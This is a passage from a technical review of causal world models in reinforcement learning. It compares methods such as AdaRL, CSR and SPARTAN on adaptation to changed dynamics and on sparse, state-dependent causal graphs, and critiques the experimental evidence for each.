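The researchers compared STICA with DreamerV3 and other dense world models on eight simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. STICA's average score was 12.4, against 10.2 for DreamerV3, although DreamerV3 was clearly better on one of the simplest tasks (19.1 against 13.6). In a separate task of pushing a particular object to a goal, STICA succeeded 33% of the time and DreamerV3 16%. But the researchers trained and tested on the same tasks, with no shift in between, so the scores don't directly measure robustness. When they removed parts of the system, the object-centred world model alone was only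 marginally better than its dense predecessor, and most of the improvement came from the networks that use the model.

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, did change something at test time. They inserted a module between the encoder of an existing world model and the part that predicts the next state. The module converts the encoder's output into variables linked by a learned graph without loops, then converts those variables back into an encoding. They trained the original model first, then the module with the rest of the model frozen, and finally the next-state predictor, using a mixture of the original and converted encodings.

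In the test, the researchers altered the current state, for example by moving one of three bodies that attract each other through gravity, and let the simulator compute what would happen next. The model then had to pick out the true outcome from a set of candidates. They did this for eight world models with and without the module. Averaged over the eight, the share of correct first choices was:

| Environment | Without the module | With the module | Models that improved |
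|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 of 8 |
| Chemical | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 of 8 |
| Flat shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| Cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 of 8 |

The most striking case is a graph neural network whose accuracy rose from 11% to 41% in the gravity environment. The 11% understates how close the original model came, since its average ranking implies that it put the true outcome second in nearly all the other cases. Elsewhere the average gains are small, and the module sometimes made ordinary predictions worse. For one model in the chemical environment, accuracy ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

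It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the causal graph. Ding and colleagues took another graph neural network in the gravity environment and removed parts of the method one at a time. The original model scored 11.5%, the full method 31.0%, and the method without the causal module 27.7%. More than four-fifths of the gain remained without the module, which suggests that most of it came from the training procedure. The module also learned from the simulator's true positions and velocities, which the original models did not have. All the paired comparisons use a single random seed.

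### Unfamiliar causes and changed mechanisms

A model with a correct causal graph can still predict badly when a relevant variable takes an unfamiliar value. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, a puck slides about 6 centimetres if it starts at 0.5 metres per second and about 25 centimetres if it starts at 1 metre per second. A sparse model might correctly identify speed as the parent but, having seen only speeds in this range, learn a straight line between the two points. At 2 metres per second it would predict 64 centimetres, while the puck would slide 102. Leaving out the mug would not change this error. Lei and colleagues' test of removing irrelevant objects, like Wang and colleagues' test, covers irrelevant influences such as the mug, not unfamiliar values of relevant variables such as speed.

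The experiments provide even less evidence about changed mechanisms. The clock, markers, two boxes and displaced planets are all unfamiliar states under unchanged rules. Ding and colleagues mention that mechanisms can be changed in their chemical environment, but report no separate results for such changes.

Both sparse and dense models will mispredict the padded puck at first, so any difference between them should show in their predictions for other objects. The padded puck stops in places and moves at speeds that were rare before, and a dense predictor for the mug takes those values as input even when the two objects are far apart. A fair test of zero-shot robustness to a changed mechanism would therefore involve gluing on the pad, leaving the models unchanged, and scoring the predictions for the block and the mug separately from those for the puck.

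## How can a model find out which mechanism has changed and relearn only that one?

When the puck a robot pushes gets a new rubber pad, the robot observes only that its predictions fail. It has to infer from a few pushes which mechanism changed and how. Several methods prepare for this by training one model on recordings from environments with different dynamics. The model uses a single causal graph and mostly the same mechanisms for all of them, and represents their differences with a change factor, a small set of numbers learned for each environment. A penalty favors models in which the change factor affects few mechanisms. In a new environment, these methods estimate only the change factor and keep the rest of the model fixed.

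Each variable then follows a rule of the form

sᵢ′ = fᵢ(Pa(sᵢ′), θₖ, noise),

where the function fᵢ is the same everywhere and θₖ is the change factor of environment k. After practice on tables with different amounts of friction, for example, a model could learn that a puck released at speed v travels v²/(2gθ). If a padded puck released at 1 metre per second stops after 13 centimetres, θ must be about 0.4, and this one number corrects the predictions for every other speed.

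This is close to ideal by the distance measure of Le Priol and colleagues, because the model stores the changed fact only once. But a dense model can have a change factor too. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination*, for instance, infers one from the agent's recent experience. A dense network with an extra input for friction might recover from a single push even if the mug's position were also among its inputs. So to show that the causal graph speeds up adaptation, an experiment has to compare the model with one that lacks the graph but also has a change factor.

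### Locating the change

A learner can locate a change by treating the environment's label as an extra variable, as *AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) does in its theory. Suppose the learner already knows the puck's current velocity and the push. If the table's label still helps to predict the puck's next velocity, the puck's mechanism differs between tables. The mug's mechanism is the same on all of them if the label doesn't help to predict the mug. Huang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such tests recover the causal graph and where it changes. The proof assumes that the learner observes the full state and that every causal dependence produces a statistical one.

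When data are scarce, the practical methods rely on the penalty instead. In the earlier example, a puck slides 25 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 5, until a pad halves the distance. Correcting the puck's mechanism improves the log-probability of the data by about 3 nats per push. Refitting the average for the unchanged mug gains only about half a nat in total, however many pushes there are, because the new average only fits noise.

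With a penalty of 2 nats for each mechanism it marks as changed, the learner will correctly mark the puck about 70% of the time after one push and 95% after two. It will wrongly mark the mug about 5% of the time. A higher penalty would reduce false alarms but delay detection of real changes.

### Giving the changed mechanism a new network

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, built a world model that learns its variables, its graph and the location of each change together. It has four parts:

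1. An encoder turns each observation into 16 latent variables, which are variables that the model constructs for itself.
2. Each latent variable has its own networks, which predict the mean and variance of its next value.
3. A first mask, a table of zeros and ones, determines which latent variables and action components each of these networks receives. This is the causal graph.
4. A second mask, R, has a row for each altered environment and a column for each mechanism. A zero means that the environment uses the shared network, and a one means that it has its own.

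The prediction for environment k is therefore

pᵏ(z′ | z, a) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ⁽⁰⁾(zᵢ′ | Pa(zᵢ′))^(1 − Rₖᵢ) × pᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾(zᵢ′ | Pa(zᵢ′))^(Rₖᵢ),

where p⁽⁰⁾ stands for the shared networks and p⁽ᵏ⁾ for the separate ones. The designer supplies neither mask. The model keeps a probability for each entry, draws masks at random during training, and adjusts the probabilities together with the networks. It maximises

Σₖ E[ELBOₖ] − λ_G × (expected number of arrows) − λ_I × (expected number of changed mechanisms).

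The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is higher when a decoder can reconstruct the observation from the latent variables and when the transition networks predict the encoder's next output. Lei and colleagues set both penalty weights to 0.01. They assume that a change leaves the arrows in the causal graph as they are, that variables do not affect one another within a time step, and that the camera stays the same. The method also requires knowing which environment each recording comes from and which environment is undisturbed.

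In a new environment, the model keeps its encoder, graph and shared networks. It learns one new row of R and new networks for the mechanisms marked in that row.

The test environment was a simulation of four particles connected by springs and electrostatic-like forces. The model trained on 2,000 trajectories from the undisturbed environment and 2,000 from each of five altered ones, in which, for example, a spring was missing or a particle could move only vertically. The model received either images or random linear mixtures of the particles' coordinates, depending on the version of the test.

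The model separated the mixed coordinates into variables that each matched a single true coordinate. Its graph contained 19 correct arrows and 8 false ones. It missed 7 true arrows, all of which represented how the electrostatic-like force depends on distance. The model found every true target of the changes but also marked 5 false ones.

Lei and colleagues then restricted one particle to horizontal movement, a change that had not occurred in training. After a single trajectory from the mixed-coordinate version, the model correctly marked only the particle's vertical position as changed. When data were scarce, it predicted much more accurately than the baselines, both from coordinates and from images. The new mechanism was easy to learn because the coordinate stopped changing, but the researchers found the same pattern after increasing a mass and after strengthening a spring.

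These results show that the model can locate a change from very little data, but not that it needs the causal graph to do so. The baselines were two versions of the dense world model used in PlaNet. One shared all its transition weights between environments, and the other learned a new transition model in each. Neither could replace only one variable's predictor. A fairer control would keep the second mask but give every predictor all the inputs, since separate predictors are enough to confine a change to one part of the model.

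The change in the test is sparse only in a loose sense. The true system has eight coordinates, two per particle, and removing one spring alters the mechanisms of four of them.

Replacing a whole network discards the parts of the old mechanism that still hold. A padded puck, for example, still slows down at a steady rate, but that rate is twice as high. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which applies similar ideas to social surveys, keeps the old mechanism and adds a learned correction to its log-probabilities. Its prior also favours explanations in which few mechanisms change. SPARTAN, a later model from Lei and colleagues, represents changes with learned intervention tokens.

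### A policy that takes the change factor as input

Huang and colleagues go further and share every mechanism between environments. Their method, AdaRL, uses the same functions and graph everywhere, and only a few numbers, called the change factor, differ. The change factor has separate parts for the dynamics, the observations and the reward. The graph includes every arrow that exists in at least one training environment, and the change factor can switch an arrow off in environments where it doesn't exist.

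The policy takes the change factor as an input alongside the state. In training, it learns to act under different conditions, such as several strengths of gravity. In a new environment, the agent collects some experience, estimates the change factor with everything else fixed, and passes it to the policy, which needs no further training. The policy receives only the variables and change factors that, according to the graph, influence the reward directly or through other variables. Noise in the camera image does not alter the best action, so the policy does not need the change factor that describes it.

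The main tests used CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The training environments varied either gravity (5, 10, 20, 30 or 40) or cart mass (0.5 to 4.5). Some new environments had values inside the training range, and others had values outside it. The agent could use 20, 50 or 10,000 samples from the new environment. The table shows scores averaged over 30 runs for agents that observed the true state and used 50 samples.

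| New environment | One fixed model for all | Change factor, no graph | AdaRL | Trained in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity 15 | 1,099 | 1,941 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity 55 | 205 | 440 | 508 | 694 |
| Mass 1.0 | 749 | 1,946 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Mass 5.5 | 371 | 875 | 1,002 | 1,406 |
| Both changed, inside the range | 365 | 1,157 | 1,428 | 1,984 |
| Both changed, outside the range | 337 | 596 | 689 | 939 |

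AdaRL also scored higher in every row than CAVIA and PEARL, two methods that learn from many tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one. More data helped only moderately. At gravity 15, AdaRL's score rose from 1,943 with 20 samples to 2,365 with 10,000.

This experiment does separate the effect of the graph from that of the change factor, because the version in the third column keeps the change factor but connects everything to everything. The graph accounted for only 20–26% of the improvement over the fixed model. AdaRL's lead over the version without a graph was statistically significant in five of the six rows. When the agents saw images instead of the true state, it was significant in only one of the four tests with changed gravity or mass.

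Huang and colleagues also tested AdaRL on the video game Pong, where it scored well above the version without a graph in several cases. With a rotated screen, for instance, AdaRL scored 19.0 and the version without a graph scored 14.3. But apart from some tests with changed rewards, the Pong environments differed only in rotation, colour, image size and noise. The ball and paddles obey the same rules on a rotated screen, although Huang and colleagues count rotation as a change in the dynamics. The CartPole results are therefore more relevant evidence for changed physical mechanisms.

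### Dynamics that drift

AdaRL assumes that the change factor stays constant within an environment, but wind and wear don't. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, let it vary over time and learn a second set of rules for how it evolves:

θⱼ(t) = gⱼ(Pa(θⱼ(t)), noise),

where the parents are change factors from the previous moment. A network with a memory estimates the current change factor from recent states, actions and rewards. For sudden changes, the method assumes that they occur at known times, such as the start of each episode.

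Feng and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, including a two-legged runner in changing wind and a four-legged robot whose mass varied. Their method earned more reward than earlier ones, and its lead was larger when the environment changed faster. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the factored structure contributed the most. The graph seems to have mattered more in these tests than AdaRL's CartPole results suggest. But the method learned while the changes were happening, so its reward reflects how well it tracked familiar kinds of change, not how fast it recovered in a new environment.

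*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) argues that a mechanism often seems to drift only because the agent observes too little of a system whose rules are fixed.

### Telling changed dynamics from new variables

*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes CSR, a method that extends Dreamer, a dense world model, with a causal graph and a change factor. Unlike the methods described so far, CSR can also add variables when a new kind of object appears. Tasks arrive one after another, and CSR goes through three steps for each new task.

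1. **Try the change factor.** CSR adjusts only the change factor, then measures the squared error of its predictions of the next observation. If the error is below the final error on the first task, CSR concludes that only the dynamics, the appearance or the reward has changed. It keeps the model and reuses the policy.
2. **Add variables.** If the error is still too high, CSR assumes that the old variables cannot describe the task, and adds new ones. A search chooses how many by weighing the reduction in error against a small cost per variable. CSR then trains the new parts, updates the rest of the model and continues training the policy.
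3. **Prune the graph.** A penalty on arrows removes variables that the current task does not need. CSR can bring them back for later tasks.

The CartPole test had four tasks. The second changed gravity and the mass of the cart. The third added friction between the cart and the track and varied it every five steps. The fourth added stronger and weaker pushes to the available actions. The maximum score was 500.

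| Method | Task 1 | Task 2: gravity and mass | Task 3: friction | Task 4: new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 500 | 398 | 312 | 356 |
| AdaRL | 500 | 468 | 410 | 408 |
| CSR | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

CSR needed 50,000 steps of experience for the first task, but only 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 for the second, third and fourth. AdaRL took 4,000 steps to adapt to the second task and never fully adapted to the third or fourth. Since AdaRL also has a graph and a change factor, its failures on those two tasks suggest that CSR's advantage came from being able to expand the model, not from its causal structure.

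The friction test was easier than it sounds because Yang and colleagues coloured the track segments to show their friction. CSR detects new variables from the error in its predicted images, so the coloured track may have revealed the change more clearly than the cart's motion did. A robot would have no such visual cue if the change in friction came from a rubber pad on the underside of a puck.

In CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin, the agents trained on easy levels, then moved to harder ones with new enemies. CSR always responded by adding variables. It learned the harder levels faster than the other methods, and its reconstructed images showed the new enemies, while those of Dreamer and AdaRL did not.

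The last test used five Atari games, each with a sequence of four tasks whose game modes and difficulty levels were chosen at random. The table gives average scores over the four tasks.

| Game | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,010 | 1,148 | 1,587 |
| Bank Heist | 1,314 | 1,285 | 1,454 |
| Crazy Climber | 68,027 | 62,565 | 88,307 |
| Gopher | 5,607 | 5,360 | 6,719 |
| Pong | 18.0 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

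AdaRL scored lower than Dreamer in four of the five games, so a graph and a change factor were not enough to beat a dense model in most of them. Yang and colleagues also ran CSR without its graph, though only on the Atari games, and the rewards rose more slowly and by less. This comparison does isolate the effect of the graph. They attribute the difference to removing redundant variables, which makes the policy easier to learn. This benefit is distinct from having fewer mechanisms to relearn.

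A high prediction error also doesn't prove that a new variable has appeared. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that new modes in Atari games usually alter the dynamics without adding visible objects. In one example, they switched off the variables that CSR had added, and the climber disappeared from the reconstructed image. They take this as a sign that the new variables captured what had changed. But the climber had been in the game from the start, so the new variables had at least partly replaced the old ones in representing it.

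CSR's threshold could also fail in simpler ways. A new task with more random noise might exceed it even if nothing new has appeared, and a small new object might change too few pixels to reach it.

### Where the recipe breaks down

Training environments can be too few. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in new environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in the best case, one term of it is

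√(ln(2n/δ) / (2(n − 1))),

where n is the number of training environments and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With five environments, as for gravity in CartPole, and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.81, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 500 environments. The experiments went much better than the bound requires, but they varied only one or two physical quantities.

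The environments can also be too similar. Suppose every training table with more friction also had a steeper slope. A single number can then describe both differences, and nothing in the training data requires the model to separate them. If the model is later used on a level table with high friction, no value of that number describes the table. The wax and mug example has the same problem, but with two variables occurring together instead of two changes.

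A learner may also attribute a change to the wrong mechanism. If it observes only where the puck stops, a slide of half the usual length could mean that the friction has doubled or that the arm now releases the puck 29% more slowly. Both explanations involve a single changed mechanism, so the penalty can't distinguish them. A model that attributes the change to the arm will wrongly predict that the block and the mug also travel only half as far. The robot can find out which explanation is right by pushing the block, but none of these methods chooses actions in the new environment for that purpose.

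False alarms do less harm, but they waste data because the model relearns a mechanism that was already correct. When Lei and colleagues' model learned from images, it marked 31 of 80 possible targets as changed, compared with 18 when it learned from coordinates. Removing one spring should have affected four coordinates, but the model marked eight of its 16 variables.

A change factor can describe only the kinds of variation that occurred in training. Feng and colleagues say that a model fitted to changes in gravity would do badly if the wind changed instead. Adaptation can also get worse when a familiar quantity takes an extreme value. In CartPole, AdaRL reached 89% of the score of an agent trained in the new environment when gravity was 15, but 73% when it was 55. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* also reports that transfer helped only if the mechanisms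 stayed the same and the interventions were not too strong.

Lei and colleagues' model is more flexible, because a new network can represent a kind of change that never occurred in training. But the network still receives only the old parents as input. If someone ties the puck to the mug with a string, the puck's new network cannot use the mug's position. AdaRL has the same problem unless one of its training environments included such a string. According to *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, existing causal world models still lack a working account of how an intervention changes both the arrows and their strength.

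All of this assumes that the latent variables correspond to separate parts of the environment. Suppose an encoder represents the puck and the mug by the sum and the difference of their velocities. The rubber pad then alters the mechanisms of both variables, so the change no longer looks sparse. The penalties can help, since they favour variables for which few mechanisms change. This worked for Lei and colleagues' linear mixtures, but less cleanly for their images.

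Theoretical guarantees for learning from images are limited. Huang and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the graph only when it observes the true state, and Feng and colleagues note that their guarantees no longer hold for pixels. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner can recover hidden variables under certain conditions, but their proof for the change factor covers only linear dynamics, which excludes a puck that slows down and stops.

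## Are real dynamics sparse, and should the causal graph change from moment to moment?

The case for causal world models assumes that each variable has few direct causes. In the invented environment with four variables, this assumption cut the amount to relearn from 7,500 numbers to 100. Researchers have mostly tested it in environments they designed to be sparse. In standard simulated robot tasks, almost every variable can affect almost every other, but often only at certain moments, such as when two objects touch. Some newer world models therefore replace the global graph, which holds in every state, with local graphs that change with the state.

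### Looking for missing arrows in a robot simulator

Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, examined eight standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one, an agent swings a cup to catch a ball on a string, and in another it makes a two-legged robot run. The version of the simulator they used can compute derivatives, so the researchers did not have to estimate the causal graph from data. For every pair of variables, they could calculate how much a tiny change in one would alter the other at the next time step:

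Jⱼᵢ = ∂sⱼ′ / ∂sᵢ.

If the causal graph has no arrow from variable i to variable j, then sⱼ′ doesn't depend on sᵢ, and the derivative ∂sⱼ′/∂sᵢ is zero in every state. The converse also holds. Moving sᵢ from one value to another changes sⱼ′ by the integral of the derivative between those values, so if the derivative is zero everywhere, changing sᵢ never changes sⱼ′ and there is no arrow. But a zero derivative in one state doesn't rule out an arrow. If sⱼ′ = sᵢ², for instance, the derivative is zero at sᵢ = 0, although sᵢ completely determines sⱼ′.

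The researchers trained an agent for each task, recorded a million steps of its behaviour with some added randomness, and counted the derivatives that stayed below 10⁻¹² throughout.

| Task | State variables | Derivatives that were always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a cup | 8 | 0 of 64 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0 of 16 |
| Finger spinning an object | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| Finger turning an object to a target | 6 | 0 of 36 |
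| Running "cheetah" | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| Two-legged runner | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| Six-part swimmer | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.72%) |
| Two-jointed reaching arm | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |

In every task, each component of the action affected each state variable at some point, so no arrows from actions to state variables were missing. The percentages in the table are upper limits, because a derivative that was zero in all the recorded states might not be zero elsewhere.

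The counts suggest which arrows are missing. The cheetah has 18 variables, so it would have 17 zeros if one variable, the distance it has run, affected only itself. That should be true on a flat, uniform floor. The swimmer's 30 zeros would fit two such coordinates (2 × 15 = 30), and the arm's three zeros would fit its shoulder angle. If this reading is right, the only global sparsity in these tasks comes from the physics being the same everywhere on the floor. The cart is an exception, since that task had no zeros even though the cart's position on the rail should hardly matter either.

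These results probably overstate how dense the causal graph would be for a table of loose objects. Most of the variables describe a robot's own body, where moving one joint pushes on the others, whereas a puck and a mug have no such connection. The threshold is also extremely strict, since a derivative of 10⁻¹¹ counts as an arrow even though leaving it out of a model would not noticeably reduce accuracy. The study therefore shows that exact global sparsity is rare, but not that a global graph without its weakest arrows would predict badly. Pandaram and colleagues add that they looked at a limited number of tasks and recorded only trained agents, which visit a narrower range of states than untrained ones would.

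### Sparsity that comes and goes

At any single moment, the same tasks are much sparser. When the simulated finger turned an object to a target, the derivatives linking the finger to the object were zero in about 85% of time steps. In one sequence, none of these derivatives were zero while the finger was pushing the object, and about half were zero while the object turned freely. In the cup task, many derivatives were zero while the string was slack, but few were zero when it was taut or the ball was in the cup. In the cheetah task, sparsity rose and fell with the cheetah's gait.

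The share of zero derivatives took only a few distinct values in each task, and most derivatives stayed zero or non-zero for several steps before switching. Pandaram and colleagues therefore suggest that a world model could benefit from a penalty on frequent switching, with its strength guided by the typical time between switches.

They also tested whether an ordinary neural network learns this sparsity by itself. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units to predict the next state, then counted the networks' derivatives as zero if they were below 10⁻⁶. The trained networks had more zeros than an untrained one, but far fewer than the true dynamics. Even when the networks were also trained to match the true derivatives, the share of zeros remained orders of magnitude too low. Penalizing all derivatives created more zeros but made the predictions worse. Penalizing only the derivatives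 that should have been zero did not harm the predictions, but it requires knowing in advance which ones those are.

This is weaker evidence against dense networks than it seems. The networks were smooth functions, which rarely have derivatives of almost exactly zero. A network with a derivative of 0.0001 where the true derivative is zero fails the test, even though it predicts almost perfectly. Making the networks sparser barely improved their accuracy on test data from the same agents. Small leftover dependences could still cause large errors in unfamiliar states, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but this study did not test the networks in such states.

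### Why colliding objects need local graphs

Two billiard balls of equal mass roll towards each other along a line. Ignoring friction, each keeps its velocity while they are apart:

v₁′ = v₁ and v₂′ = v₂.

If they collide head-on without losing energy, they swap velocities:

v₁′ = v₂ and v₂′ = v₁.

The derivative of the first ball's next velocity with respect to the second ball's velocity is therefore 0 while the balls are apart and 1 when they collide. The local graph has no arrows between the balls before the collision and two during it. A global graph has to be correct in every state, so it must contain both arrows.

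If n objects can all collide, a global graph needs n(n − 1) arrows between different objects. Ten balls need 90 arrows, but only two are active when a single pair collides. A model built on such a graph is effectively dense. A mug at the far end of the table counts as a parent of the puck because the two could collide one day, so the model can learn a spurious dependence between them. This is why Wang and colleagues' method had no advantage in the grid world where all the objects could push one another.

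Local graphs can reduce how many numbers a learner has to estimate, as the invented environment shows. Suppose that the variable with the changed friction depends on itself and one neighbour in free motion, but on everything during contact, and that contact occurs in 75 of the 1,875 state-action combinations. With a global graph, the variable's table needs all 1,875 rows, or 7,500 numbers. With local graphs, it needs 25 rows for free motion and 75 for contact, or 400 numbers. If the new friction matters only in free motion, the learner has to relearn 100 of those 400.

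Local graphs may also make it easier to identify what has changed. A puck's friction and bounciness both affect its velocity, so a global graph gives each the same arrow and does not distinguish them. In a local graph, the arrow from friction is present while the puck slides, and the arrow from bounciness is present only when the puck hits something. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) examines the general problem of inferring a system's parameters from its behaviour, and shows that local graphs allow guarantees at least as strong as those for a global graph. In tests on four synthetic systems, enforcing local structure was often necessary to recover all the parameters.

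However, a model with local graphs has to work out which graph applies at each moment, and to do that it has to take all the objects into account. It can leave a distant mug out of its prediction for the puck only after some part of the model has detected that the mug is distant. This step can fail in unfamiliar states. Neural Production Systems, which also select influences according to the current state, failed in this way when Wang and colleagues gave irrelevant variables extreme values. A fixed global graph avoids the problem because it is the same in every state.

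### How SPARTAN draws a new graph at every step

SPARTAN, the world model of Lei and colleagues, learns local graphs inside a transformer. Each object enters the network as a token, a list of numbers describing it. In an ordinary transformer, every token gathers information from all the others in proportion to its attention weights. These weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so every object has some influence on every other.

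SPARTAN adds a switch for each ordered pair of objects. The network computes a probability from the current contents of the two objects' tokens, then uses it to randomly draw a one or a zero. A one lets information pass from one object to the other, and a zero blocks it completely. Since the probabilities depend on the tokens, the pattern of open switches changes as the objects move. A standard approximation allows training by gradient descent despite the random draws.

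The switches of a single layer don't yet show which objects affect which. If the mug influences the block in the first layer and the block influences the puck in the second, the prediction for the puck depends on the mug, although no layer connects the two directly. SPARTAN therefore counts routes through the whole network. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the tables of zeros and ones for its three layers, the count is

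Ā = (A₃ + I)(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I),

where the identity matrix I represents the information that each object carries forward about itself. In the example, this product contains three routes between different objects: mug to block, block to puck, and mug to puck. If an entry of Ā is zero, that input cannot affect that output. An influence that can take two routes counts twice, so the total can exceed the number of arrows.

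Training then looks for the model with the fewest routes that still predicts well enough:

minimise E|Ā| subject to E[prediction error] ≤ τ.

The target τ is the error of a fully connected version of the same model. The idea is that removing an arrow should not make predictions worse unless the arrow is causal. Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty on arrows was fragile, because a penalty that was too high removed every connection. They instead optimise

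max over λ, min over θ: E|Ā| + λ(E[prediction error] − τ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The weight λ grows whenever the error is above the target. The model first learns to predict and then, once the error is low enough, starts to lose its unnecessary arrows. This largely avoids having to guess how sparse the environment is, but someone has to train a dense model first to set the target.

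When inputs always occur together, such as the wax and the mug in the earlier example, the sparsest model keeps one of them, and nothing in the objective favours the right one.

SPARTAN represents changed dynamics with an additional input, the intervention token. The token is a list of learned numbers for each training environment, so it serves as a change factor. A route from the token to an object indicates that the object's mechanism has changed, and the penalty on routes keeps these routes few. Whether a route is present can also depend on the state. For example, if only the middle of a field has extra friction, the token needs to influence the ball only while the ball is there.

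In a new environment, the right token is unknown, so SPARTAN searches for one by gradient descent, adjusting the token's numbers until the model's predictions fit the new observations. The resulting token does not have to match any token from training.

### Accuracy of the graphs and predictions

The numbers below come from the revised preprint of SPARTAN, which has almost the same abstract as the version published at NeurIPS 2025. Lei and colleagues used three environments. The first was a variant of Pong with four objects: two paddles, a ball and the score. The second was CREATE, a two-dimensional simulation in which balls bounce off walls, climb ladders and get shot from a cannon. The third was recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset, with roughly 50 vehicles and 800 lane markings and other map lines per scene. The task in the traffic scenes was to predict nine seconds of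 one vehicle's motion from up to one second of observation.

The researchers compared SPARTAN with a dense transformer and with a model that learns a single global graph, as AdaRL and *Variational Causal Dynamics* do. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Measure | Environment | SPARTAN | Dense transformer | Global graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| | CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
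| | Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |
| Wrong or missing arrows | Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| | CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| | Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |
| Change in error when irrelevant objects disappear | Pong | 24.5% | 1,140% | 22.2% |
| | CREATE | 28.6% | 138% | 73.6% |
| | Traffic | 13.9% | 32.8% | – |

The global-graph model has no entries for traffic because it cannot handle scenes with different numbers of vehicles.

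SPARTAN's graphs were far more accurate than the dense transformer's, even though the researchers gave the transformer an advantage. A dense transformer has no explicit arrows, so they counted every attention weight above a threshold as an arrow and chose the threshold that produced the graph closest to the true one. That choice requires knowing the true graph, which nobody would know in an unknown environment.

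Leaving out most of the arrows barely reduced prediction accuracy. The traffic result matters most because those dynamics are real. If vehicles had depended on everything around them, a sparse model should have predicted noticeably worse than a dense one. SPARTAN learned to use vehicles in neighbouring lanes, including some far ahead, and to ignore close ones in the opposite lane. The graph errors for traffic are less reliable because the reference graphs are human judgements, which the researchers call subjective. On four graphics processors, SPARTAN took up to two weeks to train, while the dense model took less than one week.

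The last measure in the table is how much the prediction error changed, up or down, when the researchers removed every object that was not a parent of the one they wanted to predict. A perfect causal model would show no change. SPARTAN's errors changed by about a quarter in the two simulations, so some false influences remained. But in Pong, the dense transformer's error changed by an average of eleven times its original size.

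The comparison between Pong and CREATE is the best evidence for local graphs, because their advantage appeared in the environment where the theory predicts it. In Pong, the causal relations stay much the same throughout the game, and the global-graph model was about as robust as SPARTAN. In CREATE, these relations depend on which objects are touching, and the global-graph model's errors changed more than twice as much as SPARTAN's.

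In traffic, part of the benefit is available without learning a graph. Restricting the dense model to each vehicle's nearest neighbours reduced the change from 32.8% to 25.5%. In earlier work on the same benchmark, other models ranged from 25% to 38%, and a method that added altered training examples reached 22%. SPARTAN's change was 13.9%, well below all of these.

### Adaptation from five trajectories

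To measure few-shot adaptation, the researchers gave each model five trajectories from a changed environment without identifying the environment. SPARTAN had the lowest error in every environment tested. In environments from training, it often predicted as accurately as it did when given the correct token.

In those familiar environments, the model only had to recognise which of a few known changes had occurred. This takes much less data than learning a new mechanism. The unfamiliar environments were harder, but their mechanisms were not really new either. In Pong, the models trained with six kinds of change, such as gravity on the left side of the field or a left paddle that moves away from the ball, and were then tested on pairs of these changes. In CREATE, the models trained with changes such as disabled gravity or balls that go down ladders instead of up. The test environments contained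 a different number of ladders, walls or cannons, but their dynamics were either normal or changed in a way that had occurred in training. None of the tests introduced an entirely new kind of change, such as a rubber pad glued to a puck when the model has only encountered changes in gravity.

It is also unclear how much the sparse graph contributed. SPARTAN adapted by fitting one token, whereas the dense transformer adapted by fine-tuning, or continuing to train the network itself on the five trajectories. Fine-tuning adjusts many more numbers, so it could easily lose with so little data, whatever the graph. The paper lacks a comparison with a dense transformer that also fits a token. The dense transformer seems to have received intervention tokens in training too, since the paper shows the false influences it learned from them, so this comparison should have been easy to run.

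The global-graph model fit tokens in the same way as SPARTAN but adapted less well, so token fitting alone cannot explain SPARTAN's lead over it. However, the two models also use different types of network, and the global-graph model was less accurate even before adaptation, with an error 32% higher than SPARTAN's in Pong. Its larger error after adaptation may partly reflect this initial gap rather than slower adaptation. It also could not be used in the CREATE tests with different numbers of objects.

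The driver abroad is the paper's motivating example, but the researchers tested adaptation only on simulated dynamics, not on a change in traffic rules. Their traffic data came from recordings of real roads, so they could not alter the rules and used the data only to evaluate predictions, graphs and robustness to missing vehicles.

Lei and colleagues name three limits of their method. They have no proof that it finds the correct local graphs when the number of objects varies. The token can represent only changes related to those in training, so if a ball started to teleport, there might be no suitable token. Fine-tuning would eventually learn the new behaviour with enough data. The model also needs its objects already separated. In Pong and CREATE, the researchers gave it the exact outline of each object, so these tests do not test whether it can find the right variables in an image.

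### Choosing from a short list of graphs

SPARTAN makes a separate decision for every pair of objects. A simpler option is to learn a small number of whole causal graphs and assign each state to one of them, as FCDL does (Hwang and colleagues, 2024). An encoder turns the current state into a list of numbers, and FCDL finds the closest entry in a learned codebook, a short list of reference points. Each entry stands for one causal graph, which the model uses to predict the next state. The encoder, codebook and graphs are learned together.

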